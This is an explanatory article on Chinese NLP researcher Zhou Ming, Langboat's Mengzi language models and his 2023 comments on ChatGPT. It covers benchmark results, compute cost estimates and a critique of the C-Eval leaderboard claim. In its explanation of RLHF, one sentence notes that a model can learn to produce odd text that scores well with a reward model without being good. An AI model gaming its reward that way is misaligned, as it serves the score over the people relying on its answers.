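# Zhou Ming's response to ChatGPT and Langboat's Mengzi GPT in 2023

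## Zhou Ming and the Mengzi models before ChatGPT

Zhou Ming (周明) is a Chinese computer scientist who has worked for more than three decades on getting computers to process human language. He founded and runs Langboat (澜舟科技), a Beijing company that builds language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. After the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Zhou commented on it in the Chinese press, and in 2023 Langboat presented a similar model, Mengzi GPT. Zhou had argued publicly since 2021 that most businesses would do better with small models than with giant ones.

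Zhou first became known for machine translation. According to *Dr. Ming Zhou*, Langboat's biography of its founder, he received his doctorate from the Harbin Institute of Technology in 1991 and built CEMT-I, one of China's earliest Chinese–English translation systems. During the 1990s he taught at Tsinghua University and led work on J-Beijing, a Chinese–Japanese translation product, for the Japanese firm Kodensha. From 1999 to the end of 2020 he worked at Microsoft Research Asia, where he led language research. His group worked on search, the chatbot XiaoIce, and a 2018 system that Microsoft rated equal to human translators on Chinese news. He was fairly cautious about the translation result. In *The Bright Future of ACL/NLP*, Zhou (2019) showed a conference audience errors that Chinese–English machine translation still made, including a sentence in which Ecuador's embassy in London became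 the British embassy.

He gave that address as president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main international scientific society in the field. Langboat began in January 2021, soon after he left Microsoft, inside Kai-Fu Lee's investment firm, Sinovation Ventures. Lee had been the first head of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Langboat became a separate company that June.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and three designs

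A language model of this sort is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it predicts words that have been hidden in an enormous amount of ordinary text. Each wrong prediction leads to a change in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The text itself supplies the answers, so nobody has to label it, but this stage requires a lot of compute, the processing power of many graphics chips running for days or months. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a far smaller set of examples for one job, such as headlines paired with their topics. In his 2019 slides, Zhou called the combination "a new paradigm" for the field, since one pre-trained model could now be used for translation, search and question answering.

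The main designs differ in what they read and what they write. BERT, which Google published in 2018, reads a whole passage at once and fills in masked words from the context on both sides. It produces a numerical summary of the passage, and a small extra layer turns this into a label or marks an answer in the text. That suits it to judging text and hardly at all to writing it. OpenAI's GPT reads only from left to right and predicts the next token, a word or part of one. In symbols, it treats the probability of a text as a product of such predictions,

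$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and it writes by adding each predicted token to the text and predicting again. Google's T5 joins the two: an encoder reads the entire input, as BERT does, and a decoder then writes an output token by token.

In 2019, Zhou's team at Microsoft trained a single network, UniLM, to do all three kinds of prediction by changing which words each position could use. Most of what Langboat released in 2021 came from the BERT line, whereas ChatGPT descends from the GPT line.

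### The 2021 Mengzi paper

Langboat named its models after the philosopher Mencius, Mengzi in Chinese. *Mengzi*, the technical report that accompanied the first open release (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), opens with a loose translation of him: "Genuine power only comes from practicality." Four of the seven authors were Langboat interns, and Zhou is listed last.

The motto was a response to the trend toward very large models. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, describe 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, including Huawei's PanGu-α with 207 billion parameters and Inspur's Yuan 1.0 with 245 billion. Zhang and colleagues wanted models of around 100 million parameters that would outperform others of their size with "equal or less computation". They rejected two common ways of making a small model. Distillation trains a small model to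 imitate a large one, so a large model must still be trained first. Compression tends to alter the architecture, which makes the model incompatible with standard software. They therefore kept the architecture of RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of BERT, and changed only the training. A company already running BERT could adopt the new model by replacing only the parameters.

The basic model has 103 million parameters in 12 layers. It was trained for a million steps on 32 Nvidia 3090-series graphics cards, using 300 gigabytes of text from Chinese Wikipedia, Chinese news and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Three other models start from its parameters. One adds a T5-style decoder, bringing the total to 220 million parameters, and writes marketing copy, news and research reports. Another was trained further on 20 gigabytes of financial news, company announcements and analysts' reports.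 The third writes captions for images.

The changes to training were meant to extract more from each sentence. Besides guessing masked words, the model had to label parts of speech (noun, verb) and named entities (a person, a company), with spaCy, a free software library, supplying the correct tags. Langboat explains that the errors on these tasks simply add up:

$$L = L_{\text{masked words}} + L_{\text{parts of speech}} + L_{\text{entities}}.$$

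In another task, the model had to predict whether two sentences were in their original order. *孟子轻量化预训练模型* ("Mengzi lightweight pre-trained models"), a set of seminar slides by Zhou and the paper's first author, Zhang Zhuosheng, marks this task as effective and an older one, predicting whether one sentence follows another, as making no clear difference. The slides also describe a correction for masking, because ordinary training penalizes the model for filling a gap with a good synonym. The correction adjusts the penalty according to how much the masking damaged the sentence and how close the model's version is to the original.

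It is hard to tell how much any of this contributed, because the paper reports no results with one of these objectives left out. It also doesn't give the training time or the compute used to train the rival models, so the published numbers can't confirm that Mengzi achieved the stated aim of "equal or less computation".

### The CLUE results

Zhang and colleagues tested Mengzi on CLUE, a set of Chinese language tasks that Ding and Xiao list among the most widely used Chinese benchmarks for large models. The scores below are for models of nearly equal size, each fine-tuned separately for each task. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the CMRC row, which averages the exact-match rate and a measure of partial overlap.

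| Task | What the model has to do | BERT (108M) | RoBERTa (108M) | Mengzi (103M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFQMC | Decide whether two questions mean the same | 74.16 | 74.30 | 74.58 |
| CMNLI | Decide how two sentences relate logically | 79.47 | 80.70 | 82.12 |
| CSL | Recognise keywords of scientific papers | 79.63 | 80.67 | 85.40 |
| TNEWS | Sort news headlines by topic | 56.09 | 57.51 | 57.97 |
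| IFLYTEK | Sort longer texts by category | 60.37 | 60.80 | 60.68 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 59.60 | 67.20 | 87.50 |
| CMRC | Mark the answer to a question in a passage | 75.13 | 77.59 | 78.54 |
| CHID | Choose the idiom that fits a gap | 82.20 | 83.78 | 84.16 |
| C3 | Answer multiple-choice reading questions | 65.70 | 67.06 | 71.70 |

Mengzi scores slightly below RoBERTa on IFLYTEK, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement on every task is not quite right. The average gain is about 3.7 points, but more than half of it comes from the pronoun task. Without that task, the average gain is 1.6 points, and four of the remaining eight scores change by less than half a point. This is a modest but decent result for a model that costs no more to run than its rivals.

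Langboat made its name with a different result in July 2021, when a larger Mengzi model, with roughly a billion parameters, ranked first among the models on CLUE's public leaderboard. It scored 84.261 overall, compared with 83.046 for PanGu, which was some two hundred times its size, and 85.610 for the human reference. When Sinovation Ventures announced a new funding round for Langboat in early 2022, it wrote as though this were the model Langboat had released publicly the previous October. The four released models were considerably smaller, with between 103 and 220 million parameters.

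The winning entry also used extra techniques during fine-tuning, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge were mainly for competing on the leaderboard. They trained the model to imitate a stronger "teacher" (distillation again, this time for a single task) and to give consistent answers when the input changed slightly. For some tasks, they started from a model already trained on a related task. They also combined two ways of scoring multiple-choice answers and added training examples from elsewhere. On the passage-reading task CMRC, the score rose from 81.4 to 82.6 with distillation and to 85.3 with extra data, some of it translated from an English question set. On the idiom task CHID, it rose from 85.6 to 88.4, and extra data again made the biggest difference. Such techniques are common on leaderboards, but they mean that the ranking compared whole engineering efforts, in which model size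 was only one factor.

PanGu was a poor test of the value of size. Ding and Xiao report that Huawei's team stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, or about one token for every five parameters, and they cite it as an example of a Chinese model held back by lack of compute. The size of the leaderboard's runner-up is also unclear. Motian, from the QQ browser's search team, finished a fifth of a point behind Mengzi. Zhou and Zhang's slides put it in the ten-billion-parameter class, while the paper gives it about one billion. If the paper is right, the top two models were about the same size.

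The gaps between the scores are probably more informative than the ranking. Mengzi and PanGu finished 1.2 points apart, both within three points of the human score, and Mengzi beat the human score by four points on sorting headlines. Scores this close to the test's ceiling leave little room to show what a bigger model could do better.

### What such a test leaves out

Every CLUE task in the table has a closed answer. The sample questions in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "clue"* include pairs about Huabei and Jiebei, two Chinese consumer credit services. "Can I change the number of Jiebei instalments?" and "Can I change how I repay Jiebei?" are labelled 0 because their meanings differ, and the model only has to output 0 or 1. Telling the two questions apart takes some understanding and would be useful to a bank's help desk. But a high score doesn't show whether the model could explain the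 difference to a customer or follow an instruction it hadn't been fine-tuned for.

Langboat's evidence on writing is thinner. Zhou and Zhang compared their text generator with a model they call simply "GPT", on short texts written to a given title, keywords and facts. Mengzi scored 86.0 and GPT 56.0 on "controllability", a measure of whether the text reflected those inputs. The two were close on the other measures, such as overlap with reference texts and variety of wording, with GPT slightly ahead on fluency. The slides list consistency from one sentence to the next as one of four things to evaluate, but the results don't include it. Consistency was a weakness. In one example from the paper, an advertisement for a computer bag that Zhang and colleagues praise for its detail, the narrator travels constantly for work and a few lines later is a student.

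### The case for small models

Zhou was worried about cost before Langboat existed. In his 2019 address, he warned of "fierce" arms races in computing power. His example was a translation model designed by automated search, which beat the standard model by 0.2 points on the usual quality score, no more than the margin of error. In their slides, Zhou and Zhang develop this worry into an argument centred on a table of estimated training costs, which they credit only to public sources. The last column here is calculated from their figures.

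| Year | Model | Parameters (billions) | Training cost (US dollars) | Dollars per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BERT | 0.34 | 12,000 | 35,000 |
| 2019 | XLNet | 0.34 | 61,000 | 179,000 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 | 184,320 | 123,000 |
| 2019 | T5 | 11 | 1,300,000 | 118,000 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 | 4,600,000 | 26,000 |

Zhou and Zhang took this to mean that parameters had grown a thousandfold in three years and costs a hundredfold, while hardware had improved far too slowly to make up the difference. Their numbers give increases of about 515 and 383 times, so cost grew nearly as fast as size. XLNet had the same number of parameters as BERT but cost five times as much, and the slides name the quantity of training data and the power of the chips as the other factors in cost, besides size.

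Langboat, a startup, raised just under 100 million yuan in its early 2022 funding round. At the exchange rate of the time, a single GPT-3 training run would have cost close to 30 per cent of that, not counting salaries or failed attempts. By contrast, adapting a small model to a new industry took about three days on eight 3090 cards, and each new task then took half a day.

Zhou and Zhang also argued that giant models adapt poorly to particular tasks, and that a model made for one field and one task would outperform a large general one. This argument is weaker than the one about cost. Their evidence on finance does not test it, because it compares the financial Mengzi with RoBERTa, which is also a small model. Mengzi scored between 0.1 and 0.8 points higher on the measures reported. They also noted on one of their slides that GPT-3 completes tasks with no fine-tuning. A user adapts it by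 describing the job or showing it a few examples. If that worked well enough, whoever trained the giant model would bear the cost of adapting it, and the customer would need neither the cards nor the three days.

Zhou continued to favour small models in the year before ChatGPT. *澜舟科技周明* (Lin, 2021), an interview for the Chinese news site Huanqiu that December, describes Mengzi, in the reporter's words rather than Zhou's, as a project to build models of about a billion parameters that could match or exceed ones a hundred times larger. Zhou himself talked about "cognitive intelligence", meaning machines that understand language and reason from it, whereas earlier systems had only recognised faces and speech. In the funding announcement a few months later, he said in Chinese that Langboat's platform would help professionals with search, translation, analysis, forecasting, report writing and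 decisions. He did not mention a general assistant that anyone could talk to, although his Microsoft group had worked on XiaoIce for years.

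## What Zhou Ming said about ChatGPT and China's gap with American labs

Zhou's known comments on ChatGPT date from eleven days in March 2023, when OpenAI also released GPT-4 and the search company Baidu unveiled its own chatbot, Ernie Bot. On 14 March, *AIGC Company Langboat Nets more than 100 Mn in Pre-A+ Round* (Yunfeng Zhang, 2023) quoted him in English on China's strengths in AI. The next day he signed a partnership with AInnovation, an industrial AI company chaired by Kai-Fu Lee, and Sinovation Ventures published his remarks in Chinese. He then talked about chips and algorithms to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, and Gao summarised the interview on 21 March for the trade site JW Insights. On 24 March, *ChatGPT fever sparks plans for better alternatives in China* (Cheng, 2023), in the English-language newspaper China Daily, quoted his comments on costs and his advice not to chase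 OpenAI on every front.

Only the partnership statement preserves his Chinese wording. The other three are in English and probably translated, so individual words may not match exactly what he said. No similar comments from the first months after ChatGPT's release, or from later in 2023, have been found.

### What was new in ChatGPT

Zhou did not explain in any of these reports what he thought was technically new in ChatGPT, or how much of it he considered a combination of known methods. He came closest in the Yicai interview, where he said that other problems would remain even if Chinese companies had enough computing power, and that the key was a better understanding of "the essence of big models".

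Yunfeng Zhang lists ChatGPT with BERT, GPT and T5 as one of the "architectures" that Langboat's model, which Zhang calls MChat, could work with. This is a bit misleading, because ChatGPT has the same left-to-right design as GPT-3 and differs mostly in the training that OpenAI added after pre-training.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text. If a user types a question about repaying a loan, it may well add three more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions. Instruction tuning corrects this by fine-tuning the model on examples of many different tasks, each phrased as a request with a good response. According to Shandong University's course slides on the subject, the main benefit is that the model can then handle tasks that were not among its examples. The 2021 Mengzi, by contrast, needed separate fine-tuning for every task.

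OpenAI describes how it did this for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with a model suggesting replies to help them. OpenAI mixed these with older examples and fine-tuned a model from its GPT-3.5 series on them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. OpenAI took replies that the model had written, generated several alternatives to each, and asked trainers to rank them. A second network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give any answer a score $r$. In InstructGPT, ChatGPT's immediate predecessor, the scores had to predict which of two answers a person would prefer:

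$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

The chatbot then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's training also penalized the model for drifting too far from its earlier version, since a model can otherwise learn to produce odd text that scores well but isn't good.

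The InstructGPT results are probably the best support Zhou could have cited for his interest in algorithms. According to Chiao's Chinese translation of the paper, people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But this comparison measures only which answers people liked. Training on ranked answers teaches a model how to respond, and it can't do much to supply facts that a small model never learned.

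Other Chinese scientists were more specific than Zhou and stressed different things. Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, named three advances in a talk that Xie and Zhang (2023) covered for a Guiyang newspaper: cleaner data, human feedback, and engineering the whole system so that software and hardware fit together. In an April memo on the state of Chinese AI, Zhang Zhihua (2023) of Peking University regarded ChatGPT as a huge success for reinforcement learning, which until then had worked mainly in board games and other settings with clear rules. The Shandong slides credit Qiu Xipeng, who led the team behind Fudan University's chatbot MOSS, with a list of three abilities: learning from examples in the prompt, reasoning in steps, and following instructions.

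### Errors, control and safety

OpenAI warned from the start that ChatGPT sometimes gives plausible but wrong answers. None of Zhou's March remarks mentions this. Yunfeng Zhang calls Langboat's model "controllable" and treats this as a technical advantage, but then turns to its range of sizes and its knowledge of particular industries. In Langboat's 2021 slides, "controllable" had meant only that a text kept to its given inputs. That is useful in a tool for writing marketing copy, but it is much narrower than getting a chatbot to answer open questions truthfully.

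No statement by Zhou Ming on AI safety or regulation from this period has come to light. He could easily be confused with Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the unrelated security software company 360, who spoke about the subject often. Zhou Hongyi wanted a "security fence" around the technology, according to Global Times' *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation* (2023). He also urged government bodies and companies to be cautious in adopting language models, according to Shen's *Chinese tech entrepreneur says large language models should be 'kept in a cage'*. Langboat does list a manager responsible for the safety of large models.

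### Data

Zhou told Yunfeng Zhang that "China's AI advantage lies in data and scenarios" and that there was still great hope for homegrown models. "Scenarios" is the usual translation of 场景, a Chinese business term for the real settings where a company can use a technology. At the signing with AInnovation, he gave an example, saying the two companies would build ChatGPT-like models for manufacturing and other industries. AInnovation had expertise in factories and finance, and Langboat in language.

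The remark is reasonable for that purpose. A manufacturer has years of maintenance logs and a bank has years of customer calls. These records are useful for fine-tuning and testing an industry model, and an American lab can't easily get them. But they can't replace pre-training text, which has to be clean, varied and enormous in quantity, and which Chinese companies were short of.

Lin Yonghua of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence described the shortage to Wenhui Daily (2023) that June. Very little of Common Crawl, the dataset most developers start with, is in Chinese, and only 17 per cent of its Chinese sources are sites in mainland China. Lin saw this as a problem of values as well as quantity, because a model's values come largely from its training text. The academy therefore trained on its own collection, gathered since 2019, in which more than 99 per cent of the Chinese text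 came from domestic sites registered with the government.

Domestic text has its own faults. In an article excerpted in English in ChinaTalk's *China's ChatGPT Fever*, the reporter Xiao Fang complained that Chinese online writing had been getting worse for a decade, that each platform had closed off its content to keep its users, and that even contract templates were behind paywalls. Zhang Zhihua also called poor Chinese web data a main obstacle to progress in language models, but he thought China could overcome it because it had plenty of people to clean and label text.

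Zhou made no such complaint in his March remarks, although Langboat would have been affected by the shortage. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes to store, so the 300 gigabytes of text used to train its 2021 models come to at most 100 billion characters, or very roughly 100 billion tokens. That was ample for a model with 103 million parameters but would have been too little for one with ten billion, as the arithmetic below shows.

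Less than 0.1 per cent of the training data for an early version of Fudan University's MOSS model was Chinese, according to the university's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023). When a doctoral student happened to type in a question in Chinese, the model still gave a correct answer in English. So a model can learn a good deal from English text that carries over to Chinese. This helps a Chinese startup that can't find enough Chinese text, but it helps American labs just as much, and it weakens the case for a national advantage in data.

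### Compute and "very small GPUs"

According to Gao, Zhou told Yicai that the whole industry lacked computing platforms, but that developers should focus on better algorithms to depend less on computing power. "We can make big models even with very small GPUs," he said. It is unclear from the English whether he meant weak chips or only a small number of them, and he gave no size for a "big" model.

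A standard rule of thumb makes it possible to test the claim. For each token of training text, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The total is therefore

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed about $3.15\times10^{23}$ operations. A model with ten billion parameters and 200 billion tokens needs $1.2\times10^{22}$, or 26 times fewer.

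According to Gao, MOSS used 32 of Nvidia's A100 chips and ChatGPT used 30,000. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second of the kind used in training, and 40 per cent of that is a realistic rate. The table also includes the 3090, the cheaper graphics card on which Langboat trained its 2021 models, which has a peak of about 71 trillion. All the times are calculated rather than measured.

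| Training run | 32 3090 cards | 32 A100 chips | 30,000 A100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 11 years | 2.5 years | 23 hours |
| 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 5 months | 35 days | under 1 hour |

The last column overstates OpenAI's usable computing power, because so many chips rarely work together at full efficiency and some of the 30,000 were probably used to answer users. The first column also overstates Langboat's, since 3090 cards exchange data slowly.

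The bigger model also wouldn't fit in the memory of thirty-two A100s. Standard training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes for a model of GPT-3's size, and thirty-two of the higher-memory A100s hold 2.56 terabytes. A team would have to keep part of the model elsewhere and move it back and forth, so training would take longer than two and a half years. The ten-billion-parameter model needs only 0.16 terabytes.

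Zhou was right if "big" meant around ten billion parameters, roughly a hundred times the size of the basic Mengzi model. A startup could train such a model in a month or two on hardware it could afford. If he meant a model like GPT-3, he was wrong by years. Better algorithms can shorten training, but even halving the time would leave more than a year for a single attempt at a model like GPT-3, and first attempts often fail.

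Others in the industry disagreed about how much the shortage mattered. *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say* (Liu, 2023) reports the view of Zhang Zhen, who runs a technology company in Beijing, alongside more pessimistic ones. Zhang thought the shortage was no obstacle because Chinese developers could rent computing time from cloud companies around the world during idle night hours. With eight hours a night on 32 A100s, the smaller run would take about three and a half months and the larger one seven and a half years. Renting spare hours, like economising on chips, therefore works for models of modest size.

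Using a smaller model means losing quite a lot of capability. Lin Yonghua said that the base model's size and structure determine how well it understands, whether it can learn from examples in the prompt, and what general and specialist knowledge it has. Fudan's MOSS was about a tenth of the size usually reported for ChatGPT, according to Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot has potential for enterprise application* (2023). Qiu, of the Fudan team, called it a "smart kid" and acknowledged that it wasn't yet good at writing poems or solving problems, but he thought it was large enough to serve businesses after some fine-tuning.

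Zhou's backer, Sinovation Ventures, took a much harder line when Kai-Fu Lee started another company, 01.AI, to build large general models. The firm asserted in an article that small models and open ones could never match those of the big foreign companies. It argued that many open models advertised as close to ChatGPT could manage only simple conversation, and fell short in reasoning and in writing long texts. 01.AI was assembling a cluster of several thousand GPUs. Lee had a company to promote, but a benchmark of short, closed questions would not test the abilities he found lacking.

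Zhou's point about algorithms looks better in hindsight. In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and very capable model, Lee said in a Bloomberg interview, which 01.AI republished, that the scarcity of GPUs had forced DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. He guessed that its operating costs might be 2 per cent of the seven billion dollars that OpenAI spent in 2024. Lee was by then selling software for running DeepSeek's models, so he had a reason to be enthusiastic. Even on his figures, DeepSeek was spending about 140 million dollars a year, or around a billion yuan, which is far more than "very small GPUs" would cost. By Yunfeng Zhang's account, the funding round that Langboat had just closed in March 2023 raised a little over a tenth of that amount.

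### Talent

In his only known remark about staffing, Zhou told China Daily that startups hoping to build something like ChatGPT had to consider the cost of labour as well as GPUs. He was better placed than most to find staff because his group at Microsoft had trained 500 interns from more than 30 universities, according to Langboat.

Zhang Zhihua thought the main problem was a shortage of talent. China had few people who had mastered both algorithms and large-scale engineering, and he thought it was particularly weak in reinforcement learning, which he credited for ChatGPT's success. Reinforcement learning requires a good grounding in probability and statistics, and he wrote that Chinese universities could hardly offer an advanced course in it. Engineers also learn by working on big systems, which few people outside large companies could do, so he wanted the state to build a shared platform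 of computing power and data. In his account, the shortages of chips and talent are connected, and a startup can't solve the talent shortage just by paying higher salaries.

### How far behind

Zhou did not quantify China's gap with the American labs in March 2023. Those who did often used different measures. Qiu told Yicai in May that Chinese models were similar to ChatGPT in conversation but fell behind as tools for work, and would take months to catch up. Yang Zhiming, the founder of a Huawei-backed AI company, said in the same article by Liu that they were one to two generations behind. He declined to give the gap in years because OpenAI kept speeding up. Slides from Tsinghua University (2023) that July also describe a generation gap.

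Sun Maosong, a language researcher at Tsinghua, thought that ChatGPT had widened the gap and that six months of effort had narrowed it somewhat, but without "qualitative change". *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says* (Jin, 2023) gives Sun's reason, which was that nobody yet understood how ChatGPT worked and catching up would depend on basic science. Zhou had said something similar in March about the essence of big models, though he wanted to save on chips, while Sun was hoping for a new theory.

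Zhou Hongyi, who was launching his own chatbot, gave the most optimistic estimates. In March he put the gap with GPT-4 at two to three years, according to China Banking News (2023). Yicai Global's *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0* (2023) reported that by June he considered Chinese models equal to GPT-3.5, and in November he told Global Times that OpenAI led by a year to eighteen months. His June claim is compatible with Qiu's view in May, since a model can converse about as well as GPT-3.5 and still be much worse at everyday work tasks.

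By 2025 Kai-Fu Lee thought the difference in quality hardly mattered any more. In his Bloomberg interview he said the leading models were all excellent, and the real question was whether OpenAI could keep up such expensive methods. Chinese companies had made this progress while the United States made the most powerful chips harder for them to buy. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, and tightened the rules a year later.

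## Mengzi GPT: the launch, the model and the evidence for it

Langboat released the first version of Mengzi GPT, then called mChat, in March 2023, the same month that Zhou made these remarks. That date comes from Sina Technology (2024), which covered a Langboat press event a year later and doesn't give the day. Yunfeng Zhang was already writing about "MChat" on 14 March, so either the model came out in the first two weeks of the month or Langboat was publicising it before release. None of the English reports from that week describes a demonstration or quotes an answer from the model.

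Sources use the names inconsistently. China Daily's *LangBoat completes Pre-A financing round* (2023) quotes Zhou on two years of work on the "Mencius large model", which must mean the whole family that began in 2021. MChat was the new chat model, but Yunfeng Zhang also uses the name for all the models behind Langboat's products. By 1 September, Langboat (2023) was calling the chat model 孟子GPT, in a notice about the company's place on a list of 125 generative AI companies to watch. Some English texts call the company "Lanzhou Technology", after the pronunciation of 澜舟.

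### The funding round

Langboat announced new funding in the same week. Beijing Zhongguancun Science City led the round, and two earlier investors, Sinovation Ventures and Eight Roads, invested again. Zhou told China Daily that Langboat would spend the funding on research, product development and marketing.

The size of the funding round is uncertain. Yunfeng Zhang's headline gives it as "more than 100 Mn", presumably yuan, or about 15 million dollars. But AVCJ, a trade publication on Asian private equity, reported on 20 March that the size was undisclosed. Sinovation said only that Langboat had raised several hundred million yuan in twelve months, while China Daily gave a similar figure as the total since the company's founding. Langboat's early 2022 round raised just under 100 million, so the later money probably exceeded 100 million, though not necessarily all in one round.

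Either way, Langboat had far less funding than the startups trying to match OpenAI. In *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*, a ChinaTalk article from late 2023, L-Squared and Zhang report that Moonshot AI had raised nearly two billion yuan since April 2023 and Zhipu AI more than three billion since 2019.

### What Langboat published about the model

In March 2023 Langboat advertised Mengzi GPT for conversation, translation, writing and information extraction (pulling facts such as names and amounts out of a document). It offered the model in sizes from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, depending on the customer.

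According to AVCJ, Langboat also claimed that MChat was more affordable than OpenAI's GPT series because it could run with as few as a billion parameters. A model of that size needs roughly 175 times less computation per token than GPT-3, but the saving comes entirely from its size. A Mengzi model with 100 billion parameters would still need more than half of GPT-3's computation. The claim also includes no evidence that the billion-parameter version could do the same work.

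The claim that MChat was "compatible" with BERT, GPT and T5 makes more sense if it refers to the whole Mengzi family of models. Langboat's *Mengzi GPT*, an undated technical introduction, says that the company built BERT and T5 models as well as GPT ones and used them in its information extraction and translation products. The chat model went through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and "alignment", the same broad sequence as ChatGPT. Langboat doesn't say what the alignment step involved or whether people ranked answers for it.

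The introduction also gives the training text as "tens of trillions" of tokens from web pages, forums, news, books, and shopping and finance sites. This can hardly describe the model of March 2023. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes

$$6\times10^{11}\times2\times10^{13}=1.2\times10^{25}$$

operations, or 38 times as many as GPT-3. A thousand A100 chips would need about three years. Langboat wrote the text after the end of 2023, so it may be describing later models, or the English may be a mistranslation of a smaller number. The same page also advertises models "from 10M to 1B parameters", apparently a leftover from the older family.

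Langboat's documentation for programmers connecting their own software to the model gives more concrete details. It lists three versions, each with a limit on how much of a conversation the model can take into account. Its sample responses are timestamped 24 August 2023.

| Version | Limit (characters) | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 4,000 | 0.1 |
| Finance | 1,500 | 0.2 |
| Code | 5,000 | 0.2 |

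Beyond the limit, the system drops the oldest messages. L-Squared and Zhang put the limits of the public chatbots they tried that November at 2,000 characters for Baidu's Ernie Bot, 8,000 for Zhipu's ChatGLM and about 200,000 for Moonshot's Kimi. Mengzi's limits were therefore ordinary for 2023, but 1,500 characters is very little for finance, where a single analyst's report can be many times longer. A customer would first have to split the report or search it for relevant passages. Langboat's listed techniques include retrieval, in which software finds such passages and passes them to the model.

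Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. If the model gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, a token scoring one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely. At 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely, so the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token. This makes answers repeatable, which a bank might well want, but wrong answers will repeat too. The documentation includes one full answer, to the question "Do you know Newton?" The lightweight model correctly names gravitation, the three laws of motion, optics and calculus, as almost any chatbot of the time would have done.

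Langboat published no technical report on Mengzi GPT comparable to its 2021 paper. It hasn't disclosed the parameter count of any named version, the proportions of the training data, the chips used or the training time. It didn't release the parameters, so outsiders could test Mengzi GPT only through Langboat's own service. Langboat's *Open-Sourced Models* lists only related models. The closest in purpose is probably a T5 model trained on 27 datasets with 301 different prompts, so that users can ask for a task in words. Another, confusingly named Mengzi-GPT-neo-base, continues texts and writes fiction.

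### The C-Eval score

Langboat's best evidence is a first place on C-Eval, a Chinese exam for language models. Huang, Bai and colleagues (2023) designed it to test advanced knowledge and reasoning in 52 subjects, from middle-school to professional level. All 13,948 questions are multiple choice, so guessing would score about 25 per cent if each has four options. One sample question requires finding the ratio (9:1) in which to mix a strong acid of pH 2 and a strong base of pH 13 to reach pH 11.

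Langboat submitted its result on 25 August 2023. The table combines the top five from Langboat's product page, *Mengzi GPT*, with ChatGPT's scores from a July copy of C-Eval's *Leaderboard*. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and "Hard" covers eight subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

| Model | Source of result | Average | Hard | Science and technology | Social science | Humanities | Other |
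|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mengzi | User submission | 71.5 | 48.8 | 62.3 | 87.2 | 76.8 | 68.6 |
| ChatGLM2 | User submission | 71.1 | 50.0 | 64.4 | 81.6 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
| InternLM-123B | User submission | 68.8 | 50.0 | 63.5 | 81.4 | 72.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 | C-Eval team | 68.7 | 54.9 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| AiLMe-100B v2 | User submission | 67.7 | 55.3 | 65.4 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 64.0 |
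| ChatGPT | C-Eval team | 54.4 | 41.4 | 52.9 | 61.8 | 50.9 | 53.6 |

Mengzi's lead comes from social science and the humanities, where it beat GPT-4 by about 10 and 12 points respectively. It came last of the top five in science and technology and on the hard subjects. These results suggest good Chinese schoolbook knowledge but weaker reasoning, although remembered facts also help with science questions.

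The lead over ChatGLM2 is too small to mean anything. About 12,300 of the questions count toward the score, so the standard error of a result like Mengzi's is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.715\times0.285}{12{,}300}}\approx0.004,$$

or 0.4 points, which is the whole gap. The lead over GPT-4 is larger, at 2.8 points, but the way of asking matters nearly as much. C-Eval (2023) gives GPT-4 66.4 per cent when it sees only the question and 68.7 when it first sees five examples with answers. *CLEVA* (2023), which introduces a rival testing platform, names exactly this problem of incomparable prompting as a major weakness in tests of Chinese models, along with contamination, where test questions turn up in the training data.

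Developers run their models themselves and upload the answers. C-Eval keeps the correct answers secret, which makes cheating harder, but anyone can download the questions. C-Eval allows up to five submissions a day and lets developers choose whether to publish a score, so a team can keep adjusting its model and show only the best result. There is no evidence that Langboat took advantage of any of this. Still, Langboat produced the answers that C-Eval scored at 71.5, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the result.

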